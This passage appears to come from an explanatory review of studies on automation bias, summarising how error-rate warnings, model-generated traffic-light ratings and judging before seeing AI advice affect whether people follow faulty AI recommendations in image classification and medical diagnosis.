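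Participants classified pictures of fictitious tissue samples as healthy or diseased by judging which of two cell colours was more common. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples, and it was wrong about all ten samples with one particular mixture of colours, 40% of one and 60% of the other. In the first experiment, each of the 175 students was told either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, some of the 198 participants saw a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes.

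The table below compares the samples on which the AI was wrong with samples that had the reverse mixture, which should have been about as difficult but came with correct advice. The values of d′ and c are rough because they come from group averages.

| What people were told | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nothing | 29% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
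| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Experiment 2: nothing | 30% | 6% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 2.5 | 0.3 |

The warnings made people more willing to reject advice, but also seem to have made them better at choosing which advice to reject. If the "20% wrong" warning had only lowered their threshold for rejecting advice, they would have rejected about 14% of the correct advice on these samples, twice the share they actually rejected. As with Nahar and colleagues' warning about false statements, people could check the answers themselves once they had a reason to. Vicente and Matute's participants had passed a practice test without the AI.

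Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, but their evidence is weak. The group told "20% wrong" did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the trials with wrong advice, and it did not differ significantly from the group told "80% correct". Stating the error rate may help whether it is framed as errors or as accuracy.

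Even a warned person may do worse with a faulty AI than without one. The third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that saw the warning but worked without AI advice. This group made fewer errors on the critical samples than the group that had both the warning and the advice.

The AI's influence also lasted after the researchers switched it off. In the second experiment, people then misclassified about 28% of the critical samples if they had not seen the warning and about 14% if they had. Blind scoring, which hides an AI's verdicts from the evaluator, may therefore not remove the AI's influence if the evaluator has already worked with it long enough to adopt its tendencies.

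People can't tell from a warning about a whole system which of its answers to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to supply that information. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic-light colour that three other language models had given each recommendation.

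Doctors given both the stated accuracy and the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors given neither (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers who scored the reasoning did not know which group each doctor belonged to. The result doesn't show which of the two kinds of information raised the scores. The traffic light seems more likely to improve d′ because it distinguishes one recommendation from another.

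The overall score also combines cases where the advice was sound with cases where it was faulty. If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, doctors improved by about 15 points on those. They could instead have improved by more than that on the faulty cases and done somewhat worse on the sound ones. And if the rating models share ChatGPT's mistakes, a green light could make doctors more willing to accept those mistakes.

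### Judging before seeing the output

Another remedy is to have people form their own opinion before they see the AI's advice. Gaube and colleagues (2021) note that doctors typically examine a case before asking a colleague about it, whereas software may present its advice immediately. Doctors could then search for evidence that supports the advice, which is the same confirmation bias that affects interviewers with a hypothesis.

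Two studies recorded people's judgements before and after they saw AI output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw an AI's output and could then revise their answers. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they usually cited trust in the AI. Someone who judges first can therefore become surer of the same verdict without looking at the image again.

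The other study, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, concerned Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Over about 1,030 decisions, examiners corrected a wrong first judgement after correct AI advice 86 times. But in 16% of cases, or about 165 times, they reached the wrong diagnosis despite correct advice. Non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after correct advice. Judging first may therefore be a disadvantage if people become attached to their own answers and reject good advice.

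When the AI was wrong, examiners kept a correct first judgement 50 times and corrected a mistaken one five times. The reported figures imply that they reached the right diagnosis in just over a third of cases when the AI's advice was wrong and in about 81% when it was right. Part of this gap is probably due to the difficulty of the cases, because images that an AI gets wrong may also be hard for people.

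Neither study randomly assigned other people to see the AI's output from the start, so neither can show that judging first reduces automation bias.

Judging first also takes some of the time the AI is supposed to save. A doctor can quickly note a diagnosis before looking at the AI's, but writing a whole reply to a patient before reading the AI's draft would make the draft pointless. It might be enough to list the facts the reply must contain and check the draft against them. This would help the doctor notice omissions, which are easy to miss when every sentence in the draft is true.
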